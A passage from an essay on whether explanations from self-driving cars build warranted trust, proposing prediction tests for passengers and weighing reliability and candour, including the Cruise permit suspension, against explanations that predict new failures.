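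Passengers could take a simpler version of the test. Researchers would show them a few of a car's failures with a true explanation, a plausible false one or none, and ask how much they trusted the car. They would then stop a series of new videos just before the critical moment and ask the passengers to predict whether the car would cope. If the false explanation raised trust as much as the true one but left predictions no better than having none, the extra trust would be worthless as evidence. True explanations may do better. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who received fuller explanations of an AI system became better at predicting its behaviour, though the explanations took more time and attention to absorb.

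Better predictions would help passengers only if they led to better choices, such as not ordering a robotaxi in fog. Pedestrians and cyclists have more to gain. They choose when to step or pull out in front of a car, so they need to know which road users it tends to miss.

### Reliability and candour instead

Some people think this gives explanations too much importance. They believe a company earns trust by running cars that seldom fail and by telling the truth quickly when one does. Much of the evidence supports this view. For example, one robot's explanations worked no better than its apologies, and Kaufman and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations don't make up for bad driving.

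A company can be candid about a failure it doesn't understand. It can release the recording, the sensor logs and the mileage while admitting that it doesn't know why the car braked. Outsiders can then look for the cause and tell if the company is hiding something. In 2023, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because, according to the state, the company had misrepresented safety information. Explaining the software fault could not have restored the state's trust, since a regulator who doubts the facts a company reports has no reason to believe its explanation of them.

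However, the passengers in the simulator were most anxious when the car revealed most of its errors, even though none of those errors affected the driving. A company that discloses every labelling error may lose customers to one that doesn't, which is a good argument for requiring all companies to report the same things.

The case for reliability and candour seems right for passengers. A passenger can't retrain the network or restrict where it drives, and a good crash record gives her most of the information she needs to decide whether to get in. A regulator, however, has to decide whether the cars may enter another city or return to the freeway after an update. Honest reporting of past failures doesn't settle that, and a record from the old streets and the old software provides only part of the evidence needed. An explanation that has correctly predicted new failures can provide some of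 the missing evidence, whether or not it increases anyone's trust.
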